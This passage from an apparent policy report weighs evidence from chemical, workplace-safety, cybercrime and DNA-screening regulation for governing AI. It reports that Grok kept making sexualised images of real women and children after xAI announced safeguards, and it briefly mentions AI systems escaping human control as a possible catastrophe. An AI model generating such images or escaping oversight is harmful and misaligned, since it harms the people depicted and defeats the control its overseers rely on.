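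The postponement may also affect how firms respond to the next deadline. Companies that spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained little by it, while others saved money by waiting. A firm that expects another postponement will think a penalty is less likely than it appears from the Act, and will put off the work again.

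## Studies of rules and pledges in other industries

Too few AI developers are outside the pledges and laws to form a comparison group, but chemical plants and factories number in the thousands. Only some of them joined voluntary programmes, and only some were inspected, so researchers can estimate what would have happened without the pledge or the inspection.

Firms that join a programme differ from those that don't, and the comparison has to allow for this. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, 2012), testimony to Congress, gives an example from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Members of OSHA's voluntary programme have injury rates far below their industry's average, but a below-average rate is also a condition of membership. Suppose that 100 average firms adopt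 the programme's methods and the methods do nothing. Two years later some firms will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join, so the members will appear to have improved. The higher audit scores of the AI companies that signed the White House pledge first could be misleading in a similar way.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but left each company to set its own targets, so a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own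 progress. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members among about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that federal law requires plants to report, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. To avoid penalising large plants or dirty branches of the industry, they compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit.

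The firms that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in their branch. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. They are therefore cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, and more confident that it didn't make members improve faster.

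Members might have looked worse at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used data on 3,278 plants up to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between firms that joined and those that did not. To do this, they used factors that affect whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect its pollution. They also found no benefit. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list both studies among those in which researchers argue that such programmes can be counter-productive.

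The results for accidents are more encouraging. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership made accidents at a firm's plants substantially less likely. One possible reason is that an explosion injures the firm's own workers and stops its production, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If so, voluntary programmes work better where firms already have a private reason to act and mainly need to learn how. An AI developer has a stronger private reason to stop its agents from damaging its own systems than to prevent a stranger from using its model to make a weapon.

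Responsible Care did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one firm's accident did less harm to other chemical firms after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. King and Lenox describe how such a programme can act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad members look alike. This could weaken the only penalty for breaking a pledge. In the earlier compliance example, a firm that expected to lose $12 million in reputation and business from a breach would spend $10 million to keep its promise. If a joint pledge persuaded the public that every signatory was responsible, and so cut the expected loss to $8 million, the firm would do better to break its promise.

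Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory for its members in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically significant average effect of certification on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The result is still a warning about the Joint Commitment of September 2026, whose signatories are now hiring external auditors. These auditors may confirm that a company has the promised procedures without finding out whether they work.

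### The 33/50 programme

Governments also run voluntary programmes. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined this "33/50" programme. Participants got publicity and certificates, and companies that refused or dropped out faced no penalty. The EPA announced that participants had reached the 50% goal a year early.

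That result is not clear evidence of success, because cuts that companies had made before the programme began counted towards the goal, and releases were falling among non-members too. Researchers who tried to separate the programme's effect from this trend disagree. An early study by Khanna and Damon found significant reductions. Innes and Sam (2008) report a later argument that the effect disappears once the analysis accounts for year-to-year changes that affected all firms.

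Much of the disagreement is about the right comparison group. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, studied 2,034 plants, all owned by companies that had joined the program. Only some of these plants also made their own commitments to the EPA. A company could claim the publicity if even one of its plants took part, so an individual plant gained almost nothing by committing. Vidovic and Khanna found that the plants' own commitments made no difference to their releases.

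This comparison is a good test of a promise that brings no reward, but a poor test of the whole programme. If a company's head office joined and then told all its plants to cut releases, the plants without a commitment would improve too, and the comparison would miss that effect. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) also uses plant-level data and finds that releases fell significantly faster at participating plants. The effect looked weaker when the analysis counted a whole company as participating.

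There is more evidence that plants changed their practices than that they released less pollution. *Inducing pollution prevention adoption* reports that participants were 38% more likely than non-participants to adopt pollution prevention practices. Similarly, AI companies' pledges have been most effective at spreading practices, such as publishing a safety framework, and there is less evidence that they reduced harm.

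All these comparisons could also underestimate the effect of pledges. If an industry makes a pledge because it fears a new law, non-members fear the same law and may clean up too. Members and non-members would then look alike even though both had changed their behaviour, but at least part of that change would be due to the threat of a binding rule.

### Promises backed by a regulator

Some voluntary programmes operate alongside strong enforcement. Vidovic and Khanna give the example of Mexico's Clean Industry Program, in which certified firms can in effect delay inspections and possible fines. The voluntary promise benefits these firms because the regulator could otherwise punish them.

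Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data on industrial plants covered by the federal Clean Air Act to test when plants keep commitments to police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching both them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through.

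The two findings about enforcement are compatible. A threat can make a reluctant firm sign, but signing takes little effort, and the firm may do nothing more unless somebody checks. Surveillance was not assigned to plants at random, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern. The finding about poor compliers is still a reason to doubt AI pledges, because the developers most likely to cause harm are probably the least likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

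#### Nuclear operators policing one another

The best-known example of successful peer regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies set up in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects its members' plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other", because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. He judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

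King and Lenox take from Rees's work several conditions that Responsible Care lacked:

- INPO had even fewer members than Responsible Care, so each could watch the others more easily.
- Government regulation reduced economic competition between the companies.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish an operator that ignored INPO. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

INPO has used this last condition. King and Lenox report that it twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. In the race model, commitments worked because those who broke them faced a sanction. INPO had no legal powers, but it could turn to the commission for a sanction. A trade association often can't impose penalties directly, because competition law limits what rivals may agree to do to one another.

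The evidence that INPO improved safety is weaker than its reputation suggests. Every American nuclear operator belongs to it, so there is no comparison group, and the regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island. Rees's case study plausibly explains how INPO worked but can't show how much of the improvement it caused.

Frontier AI has some of these conditions. There are few developers, and the public may blame all of them for one company's disaster. But they compete fiercely, and no US regulator can shut down a model the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor. The Frontier Model Forum could imitate INPO's inspections, but it would have no such regulator to turn to if a member ignored the results. The European Commission is the closest equivalent, because it can order a model off the European market.

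### Inspections chosen at random

The best evidence on binding rules comes from workplace safety. Between 1996 and 2006, California's regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012, *Science*) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen. Random selection matters because many inspections follow a recent accident or a safety complaint, and injuries tend to fall after a bad year anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison can make inspections look more effective than they are.

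Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Levine told Congress that the decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied. A 26% reduction saves the average firm around $6,600 a year on a workers' compensation bill of about $25,000.

The researchers took their injury figures from compensation claims instead of the records OSHA requires firms to keep, because an inspection can change what firms record. After OSHA imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Anyone relying on those records might have concluded that enforcement made work more dangerous.

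The regulator in the study chose which firms to inspect at random, but the researchers didn't have the full list it drew from, so they had to find matching firms to compare them with themselves. Because the study was therefore not quite a true randomised experiment, a Department of Labor review rated its causal evidence as moderate, though it noted that the two groups had been similar before the inspections.

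In a later study, the same three researchers followed 13,251 workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. The federal OSHA had used a proper lottery to choose which of these workplaces to inspect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports the result of the researchers' pre-specified analysis. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later gave a larger estimate.

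| Source | Comparison | Effect of an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | 409 inspected firms in California and 409 matched firms | 9.4% fewer injuries |
| Arnold Ventures | Federal lottery, analysis specified in advance | 4% fewer serious injuries over about four years |
| Johnson and colleagues | Federal lottery, published paper | 9% fewer serious injuries over five years |

The 4% estimate just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time if inspections did nothing. It is probably too low, because within three years of the lottery inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that had lost it. The federal evidence seems to support an effect between 4% and 9%. That effect is modest, but it was cheap for OSHA. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented between 0.8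 and 2.4 serious injuries, or roughly $1,400 to $4,300 per injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on safety.

Safety law covered both the inspected and the uninspected firms, so these studies measure the effect of inspecting a firm, not of passing a law. In the compliance condition, inspection is closest to a rise in the chance of detection. The inspectors may also have helped by giving advice or pointing out hazards to managers, which a regulator could do without any penalties. The studies leave out any improvement at other workplaces that feared being inspected next, so they could understate the total effect of enforcement.

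Johnson and colleagues also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where an inspection would help most, and nearly as many by choosing those with the most expected injuries. An AI regulator wouldn't need a lottery to choose among frontier developers, because it could inspect them all. It would still have to choose what to inspect inside each company and, by the same logic, it would do best to choose the systems whose failure would do the most damage.

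### Whether rules favour large firms

The Californian inspections are some evidence against the common argument that AI regulation would drive small firms out of business. The firms had only about 34 employees on average, and by 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Levine also found no significant effect on employment, payroll or sales, though the sales estimate was imprecise and is compatible with a fall of up to 8%.

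The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a less reassuring example. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became about 17% more concentrated, and suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

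Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. The study therefore supports the claim that a binding rule can favour incumbents, at least for a while and where firms expect enforcement. It doesn't measure the law's benefits for privacy.

The size of the effect in AI would depend on whom the rule covers. If compliance cost $10 million a year whatever a developer's size, it would take 0.02% of revenue from a developer with $50 billion and 10% from one with $100 million. California's SB 53 avoids most of this problem by placing its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, for which the same cost would be at most 2%. But a revenue threshold doesn't prevent what happened among the websites' suppliers, where the effect came from customers' choices. A hospital that fears liability may prefer a model from a famous company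 even if the law exempts smaller developers.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

The chemical studies were possible because the law forced every large plant to report its emissions in pounds. King and Lenox write that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". AI has no comparable measure of danger. Counts of incidents come mostly from developers, so, like OSHA's injury records, they depend on how carefully companies report. Researchers would need something like compensation claims, which exist for other reasons and don't have this problem. Security logs at the companies that AI agents break into might work for cyberattacks.

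Even with good measurements, there are too few developers for this kind of study. With 409 firms in each group, the Californian estimate had a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. With ten developers in each group and everything else the same, the margin would be about 50 points, far too wide to detect a 9% improvement. Randomisation is more practical within a company. An auditor could choose at random which safety tests to repeat or which agents' records to read, then compare the teams it checked with those it didn't.

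Fast change is a problem for both rules and pledges. The benefit of a workplace inspection lasted for years because factories change slowly. A frontier developer may replace its main model within months, and a regulator can learn little about the new model's abilities from an inspection of the old one. An AI regulator would need to check continuously, or to inspect things that change less, such as how the company protects its model weights or who has the authority to stop a release.

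Safety inspectors know which hazards injure people because thousands of workers have been hurt by them, so they can tell a factory to put a guard on a machine. Nobody has a similar record for AI systems that escape human control, a catastrophe that may happen only once. The evidence on inspections applies best to precautions that experts already understand, such as isolating a model during a dangerous test or limiting access to its weights. It applies much less well to a requirement that a developer show its model is aligned, because an inspector wouldn't know what to look for.

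## Field evidence on people who misuse AI

Nobody has a list of the people who want to use AI to harm others, so regulators can't inspect them as they would a factory. A policy can affect them in three ways. Deterrence keeps them from trying because they fear arrest, and denial stops them from getting the tool or material they need to succeed. Displacement weakens both, because people carry on with a different product or in a different place.

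Suppose 100 people want to use an AI model for an attack. Fear of arrest deters 20 of them, and the model's safeguards block 60 of the other 80, so 20 attacks go ahead. If half of the 60 then find another model that helps them, the total rises to 50. Researchers who studied only the first model would conclude that the policy had prevented 80% of attacks, when it had prevented 50%.

A duty on developers works mainly by blocking misuse rather than deterring it, because it puts safeguards in the model but a malicious user usually still risks little by asking. A developer can add some deterrence by reporting suspicious accounts to the police, if it knows who its users are.

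Voluntary terms of use do even less to deter misuse. Someone planning a cyberattack is already willing to commit a crime, so a contract that forbids it won't stop them. The terms mostly help the company by giving it a clear right to close the account.

There are few field studies of AI misuse, partly because developers hold the records. Most evidence on deterrence comes from older kinds of online crime.

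### Police action against attack services

Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20. Like AI models, booters let people do things that used to require technical skill. Many customers are young people who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game.

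Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, counted attacks with decoy servers that attackers mistook for useful ones. They compared each week's total with the number that the earlier trend and the time of year would predict. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests. Attacks then ran 32% below the prediction for ten weeks. The effect varied with the country where the victims were:

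| Victims' country | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| United States | -49% | 9 weeks |
| Russia | -33% | 9 weeks |
| Germany | -28% | 8 weeks |
| United Kingdom | -27% | 9 weeks |
| Poland | -23% | 3 weeks |
| Netherlands | -16% | 8 weeks |
| France | No significant change | |

France may have been an exception because it has its own French-language booters, whose customers might not have heard the news.

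Police action can also provoke attackers. After police took down Webstresser, a large booter, in April 2018, attacks fell 21% overall for three weeks, but attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled. Collier and colleagues think the increase was revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

In October 2016 HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter section and banned booter ads. Attacks then fell by 30% for 13 weeks, the longest effect of any measure. This was a private company's decision, but it was only loosely voluntary, since it followed a phone call between the forum's owner and an FBI agent.

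To make these estimates, the researchers first looked for periods when attacks fell well below the prediction and then matched them to events in the news. Those three years had about a dozen police actions and court cases, so a match or two could be a coincidence. The differences between countries make coincidence less likely for the larger operations.

#### Later takedowns

A bigger operation began in December 2022, when the FBI seized the domains of 48 large booters, about half of those operating at the time. British police also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, found that attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% but recovered within about six weeks. The study had no comparison countries because the operation was global. Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so the researchers regard the estimate as an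 upper limit.

Twenty-five of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. They had lost 80–90% of their visitors, but the number of attacks recovered, so customers had probably moved to other services or methods. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, and this time the seizures had no clear effect on the number of attacks. The first wave of seizures may have driven out the less committed operators and left those who were prepared for another.

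If attacks would otherwise have continued at a steady rate, the 2018 operation prevented about 6% of a year's attacks, and the 2022 operation prevented between 2% and 5%. A reduction of that size may justify an operation against a crime that happens hundreds of thousands of times a year. But when a single successful attack could cause a catastrophe, a few weeks of deterrence would mostly postpone the attempt.

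Police operations continued in April 2026, when 21 countries took down 53 domains, made four arrests and sent more than 75,000 warnings to users, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF*. A security company found that attacks on European organisations fell by 42% in the first half of the year, while the largest attacks set records, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*. More than half of that period came before the April operation, so the fall is poor evidence that the operation worked. In September the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, a booter that experts said had more than 550,000 users. The department had already seized another of the service's domains in 2022, as Greig (2026) notes in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*.

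### Warnings to people about to offend

Warning people costs much less than an international police operation. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on the UK with attacks on the US, where the advertisements did not appear. With attacks in each country indexed to 100 in June 2016, the 2017 trend had a slope of 3.2 in the UK and 5.3 in the US. During the campaign, the slope fell to about zero in the UK and rose to 6.8 in the US. Vu and colleagues report that the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds and that its apparent effect vanished soon after it ended.

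Other countries have not repeated this success. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, studied seven campaigns in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. They compared each with three or four countries that had no campaign, chosen from Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30% during one Dutch campaign. Both changes could be noise, because there were so few comparison countries and attack numbers were so erratic.

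Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that one reason for the difference is that British police were also visiting suspected users at home. The visits, alone or together with the advertisements, may have had the effect that Collier and colleagues credited to the advertisements. Home visits make the risk of arrest much more believable, but they require the police to know who the users are.

Search engines and websites also warn people who look for sexual images of children. In February 2025, Google changed its warning in 11 regions to put less emphasis on reporting illegal material and more on the consequences of looking for it and where to get help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the new version reduced further such searches in the same session by 3.8 percentage points. This estimate compares the new warning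 with the old one, so the effect of showing any warning at all could be larger. Only 0.73% of users clicked through to a source of help. Several of the researchers work for Google, which designed the warning.

The same article describes a study of Pornhub, where 82% of users who got a warning did not search for such material again in that session. Some would have stopped anyway. Others may have searched on other websites, where neither study could follow them, so both studies' results combine people who gave up with people who went elsewhere.

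The content of a warning seems to matter. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that legal warnings work best when they mention the police or the possibility of tracing a user's internet address. This fits the finding from research on criminal deterrence that certainty of punishment matters more than severity. AI developers could try similar messages when a model refuses a dangerous request, and compare what users do next.

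Such warnings would probably work best on casual offenders. Vu and colleagues note that many booter customers wrongly believed the attacks were legal. An advertisement can correct that mistake, but people planning mass murder already know that it is illegal.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Denying attackers something they need doesn't depend on their state of mind, and it works best when few suppliers sell it. Someone who used AI to design a virus would still need physical material to make it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that synthetic DNA is the best place to intervene. A customer sends a genetic sequence to a provider, which makes and ships the DNA. The provider can check whether the sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

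Governments and industry have promoted voluntary screening for two decades. In *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, Stewart reports that most providers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to make both checks. The voluntary effort has shown that screening is practical on an industrial scale. It has also produced free software and a risk-based classification of more than 1.1 million sequences that regulators could adopt.

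But voluntary screening has covered too little of the industry, and some of it is poor. IFP's writers, who work for a funder of screening projects, base this judgement partly on unpublished tests they helped run or have reviewed.

The compliance condition explains why some providers don't screen. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and misused DNA would be hard to trace to its maker, so a provider expects to lose almost nothing by skipping the checks. Checking a customer by hand costs about $14, or between 7% and 20% of a typical order of $70 to $210. Having AI do most of the work cuts the cost to $1.18, at most 2% of the order, but a provider still has no private reason to pay it. Providers that do screen have asked governments to make their competitors do the same.

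#### Why 80% might be enough

IFP's target is for 80% of providers to screen orders. It rejects the common objection that screening is useless if even one provider doesn't do it. It argues that an attacker who can't tell which providers screen risks an investigation with every order, so some attackers won't try, and the police will catch some of the others.

IFP's model follows an attacker through these stages. A simpler version shows how it works. Let k be the share of providers that screen, e the share of dangerous orders that screening catches, and s the chance that a buyer whose order is caught is arrested or gives up. An attempt succeeds with probability 1 - ke. It fails and ends the matter with probability kes. Otherwise the buyer tries again. The chance of eventually succeeding is therefore

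(1 - ke) / (1 - ke(1 - s))

If screening catches 90% of dangerous orders and half of the buyers it catches go no further, the results are:

| Providers that screen | Chance that the attacker eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

Low coverage achieves little, as IFP also found. A voluntary scheme that grows from 10% to 20% of providers hardly reduces the risk, which is a strong argument for a mandate. But in this version, each further increase in coverage reduces the risk more than the last, so 80% would be a poor place to stop. IFP itself says there is nothing special about 80%.

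Follow-up matters as much as coverage. If only a tenth of caught buyers go no further, an attacker facing 80% coverage still succeeds 80% of the time. A law that requires providers to refuse orders but not to report them would therefore miss much of the benefit.

IFP supports its argument with the example of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. But car thieves steal repeatedly, which weakens the comparison. At 2% coverage, a thief who steals 100 cars has an 87% chance of taking at least one with a transmitter, while someone who needs a single successful order faces far less risk.

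#### The state of mandatory proposals

| Place | Share of gene-length DNA providers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 33% | Some providers belong to the voluntary consortium |
| United States | 25% | Screening rules for federally funded research; a bipartisan bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, is before Congress |
| European Union | 11% | The proposed Biotech Act includes screening |
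| United Kingdom | Not given | The government has made mandatory screening a priority |

New Zealand has also introduced legislation. The American funding rule falls between voluntary and binding, because researchers can avoid it by not taking federal money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the system workable but says that Congress would have to extend it to other buyers. Those buyers include nearly anyone who would want DNA for an attack, since attackers are unlikely to seek federal grants.

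The funding rule can still affect attackers indirectly by giving providers a commercial reason to screen. IFP spoke to a German provider that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that American conditions on market access could spread screening abroad in the same way, without a treaty.

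The shares in the table show that coverage depends heavily on China. If mandates made every American and European provider screen, coverage would be only 36%, and more than two thirds of the remaining providers would have to screen voluntarily to reach 80%. If the mandates also included China, coverage would be 69%, and about a third of the remaining providers would be enough. Estimates of how much a mandate would reduce the risk of a pandemic have to come from expert forecasts, because nobody can observe the attacks it prevents.

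### Open models and resold access

The 80% argument doesn't apply to AI models. Every order for DNA goes through a provider, which can check it and report the buyer, but once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can copy it without going through the developer again. If 80% of developers built perfect safeguards and one of the others released an equally capable open-weight model without them, every attacker could use that model.

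Safeguards on closed models deny a capability to attackers only until an open-weight model catches up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap was longer in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), but that was in October, a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

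A six-month delay can still prevent harm if defenders use the time. Software companies could use a new closed model to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers have anything as good. Six months is much less useful against biological weapons, because developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people usually takes years.

Open-weight developers can also limit what their models can do. Moonshot voluntarily removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one kept about five sixths of the improvement it would otherwise have made. Much of the skill needed for hacking is probably ordinary programming skill, which a developer can't remove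 without ruining the product.

This is only one test, and removing dangerous knowledge might work better when that knowledge has fewer ordinary uses. But it shows that even if every developer complied with a rule to filter training data, attackers could still end up with a much better tool than they had before.

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed models. This is limited evidence of displacement, because some attackers may have moved to open models when closed ones refused to help, but others may have chosen them for the price.

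A law could require the companies that sell access to closed models to verify their customers and watch for resale, but it could do little about copies of open models that people have already downloaded. The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. For this type of harm, requiring likely victims to secure their systems may prevent more than placing another duty on developers, because it works whichever model the attacker uses.

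### Tools that make sexual images of real people

"Nudification" tools turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake sexual image. Making these images is one of the few misuses of AI that people have tried to curb through voluntary safeguards, public pressure and law.

Most large developers' voluntary safeguards worked fairly well, but xAI's did not. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make large numbers of sexualised images of women and some of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. X first restricted the image tool to paying subscribers, then announced in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reuters reported in February that its journalists still got sexualised images from most of their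 test requests to Grok after the announcement, while chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused similar requests.

Under pressure, the company changed its stated policy within weeks, but it changed the product less. People who wanted these images only had to find the one large developer whose product would make them.

Reputational pressure has even less effect on apps that exist only to make such images, because a safeguard would destroy their business. Legal action has had some effect. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 heavily used nudification websites in August 2024, and announced the following year that ten had gone offline or become unavailable in California. The announcement doesn't show how many of their users moved to other sites, but the booter studies suggest many would have.

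The European Union has now banned nudification apps. The ban, which the Digital Omnibus added to the AI Act, also covers AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children. It began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). For prohibited practices, the Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That percentage is more than twice the maximum for other breaches by developers of general-purpose models. Fines do little to deter anonymous operators outside Europe, so the ban will probably work best on companies with business to lose there, such as xAI.

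The ban is too new for anyone to have measured its effect, but it offers a better test than most AI laws. Researchers could compare visits to these apps from EU countries with visits from similar countries outside the EU, before and after December 2026, as Moneva and Leukfeldt did with the police advertisements. They would also have to track how many victims report fake images, because users who switch to an open-weight model on their own computers would no longer be counted as visitors but would do just as much harm.

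## Natural experiments and surveys on ordinary users

Ordinary users, like attackers, switch to less restricted products, often just because the safer product has become irritating. They can also cause harm by relying on AI answers they haven't checked and passing the errors on. In an early test described in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), Kabir and colleagues gave ChatGPT 517 programming questions. It got 52% of them wrong, and people who read the answers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. At those rates, about one answer in five was both wrong and accepted. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but their users may also check less.

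A safety rule can increase total harm if it drives ordinary users to a less safe product. Suppose a product causes 10 harmful errors a year for every 1,000 users. A new rule cuts this to 5 but makes the product more annoying, so some users move to an unregulated rival that causes 20 for every 1,000. Total harm falls if fewer than a third of users move and rises if more do.

Researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment to estimate how many people would move. A natural experiment is an event that changes conditions for one group of people but not for a similar group.

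### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. OpenAI cut off access from Italian internet addresses. According to Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, the authority let the service return on 28 April, after OpenAI had published more about its use of data and given Europeans a way to object to it. A general privacy law placed the duty on OpenAI, but its enforcement left Italian users without ChatGPT for four weeks.

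Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), within three weeks of the block. They compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a piece of software on a given day fell by about half on the first two working days, then returned to normal. Their total activity did not change. Users who listed no organisation showed no change.

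Italians also looked for ways round the block. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, jumped on the first working day and then declined over the next three. Use of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, rose by nearly 10% that week through its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, but hardly changed through the ordinary ones. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought releases had probably fallen because developers spent time getting round the block.

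Their 2024 paper replaced this one and reached a different conclusion. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain, and measured output more broadly over four working days before and after the block. Overall output didn't change significantly. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced users closed slightly fewer reported problems. Possible explanations for the beginners' gains are that ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code or distracting them. The paper now calls the evidence on circumvention tentative.

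*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, found nearly the opposite. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for the eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT block, the four weeks of the block and the four weeks after. Losing ChatGPT reduced Italians' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, developers' knowledge sharing, such as reviewing one another's code, rose by 9.6%. The gains in output went mainly to beginners, while more experienced developers gained more in sharing knowledge and learning new skills.

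Bonabi and colleagues reasonably argue that a few days are too short to show the effect on software projects. But their 6.4% drop in output averages in developers who never used ChatGPT. If a third of them did use it, output among those users must have fallen by about 19%. That seems large for a tool four months old, when GitHub's own AI assistant was still available and a VPN took minutes to set up. Also, only one country in all these studies had a block, so anything else that changed in Italy that April could look like an effect of the block.

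The block affected people besides programmers. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) reports that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate during the block, and that the gap between buying and selling prices of shares widened.

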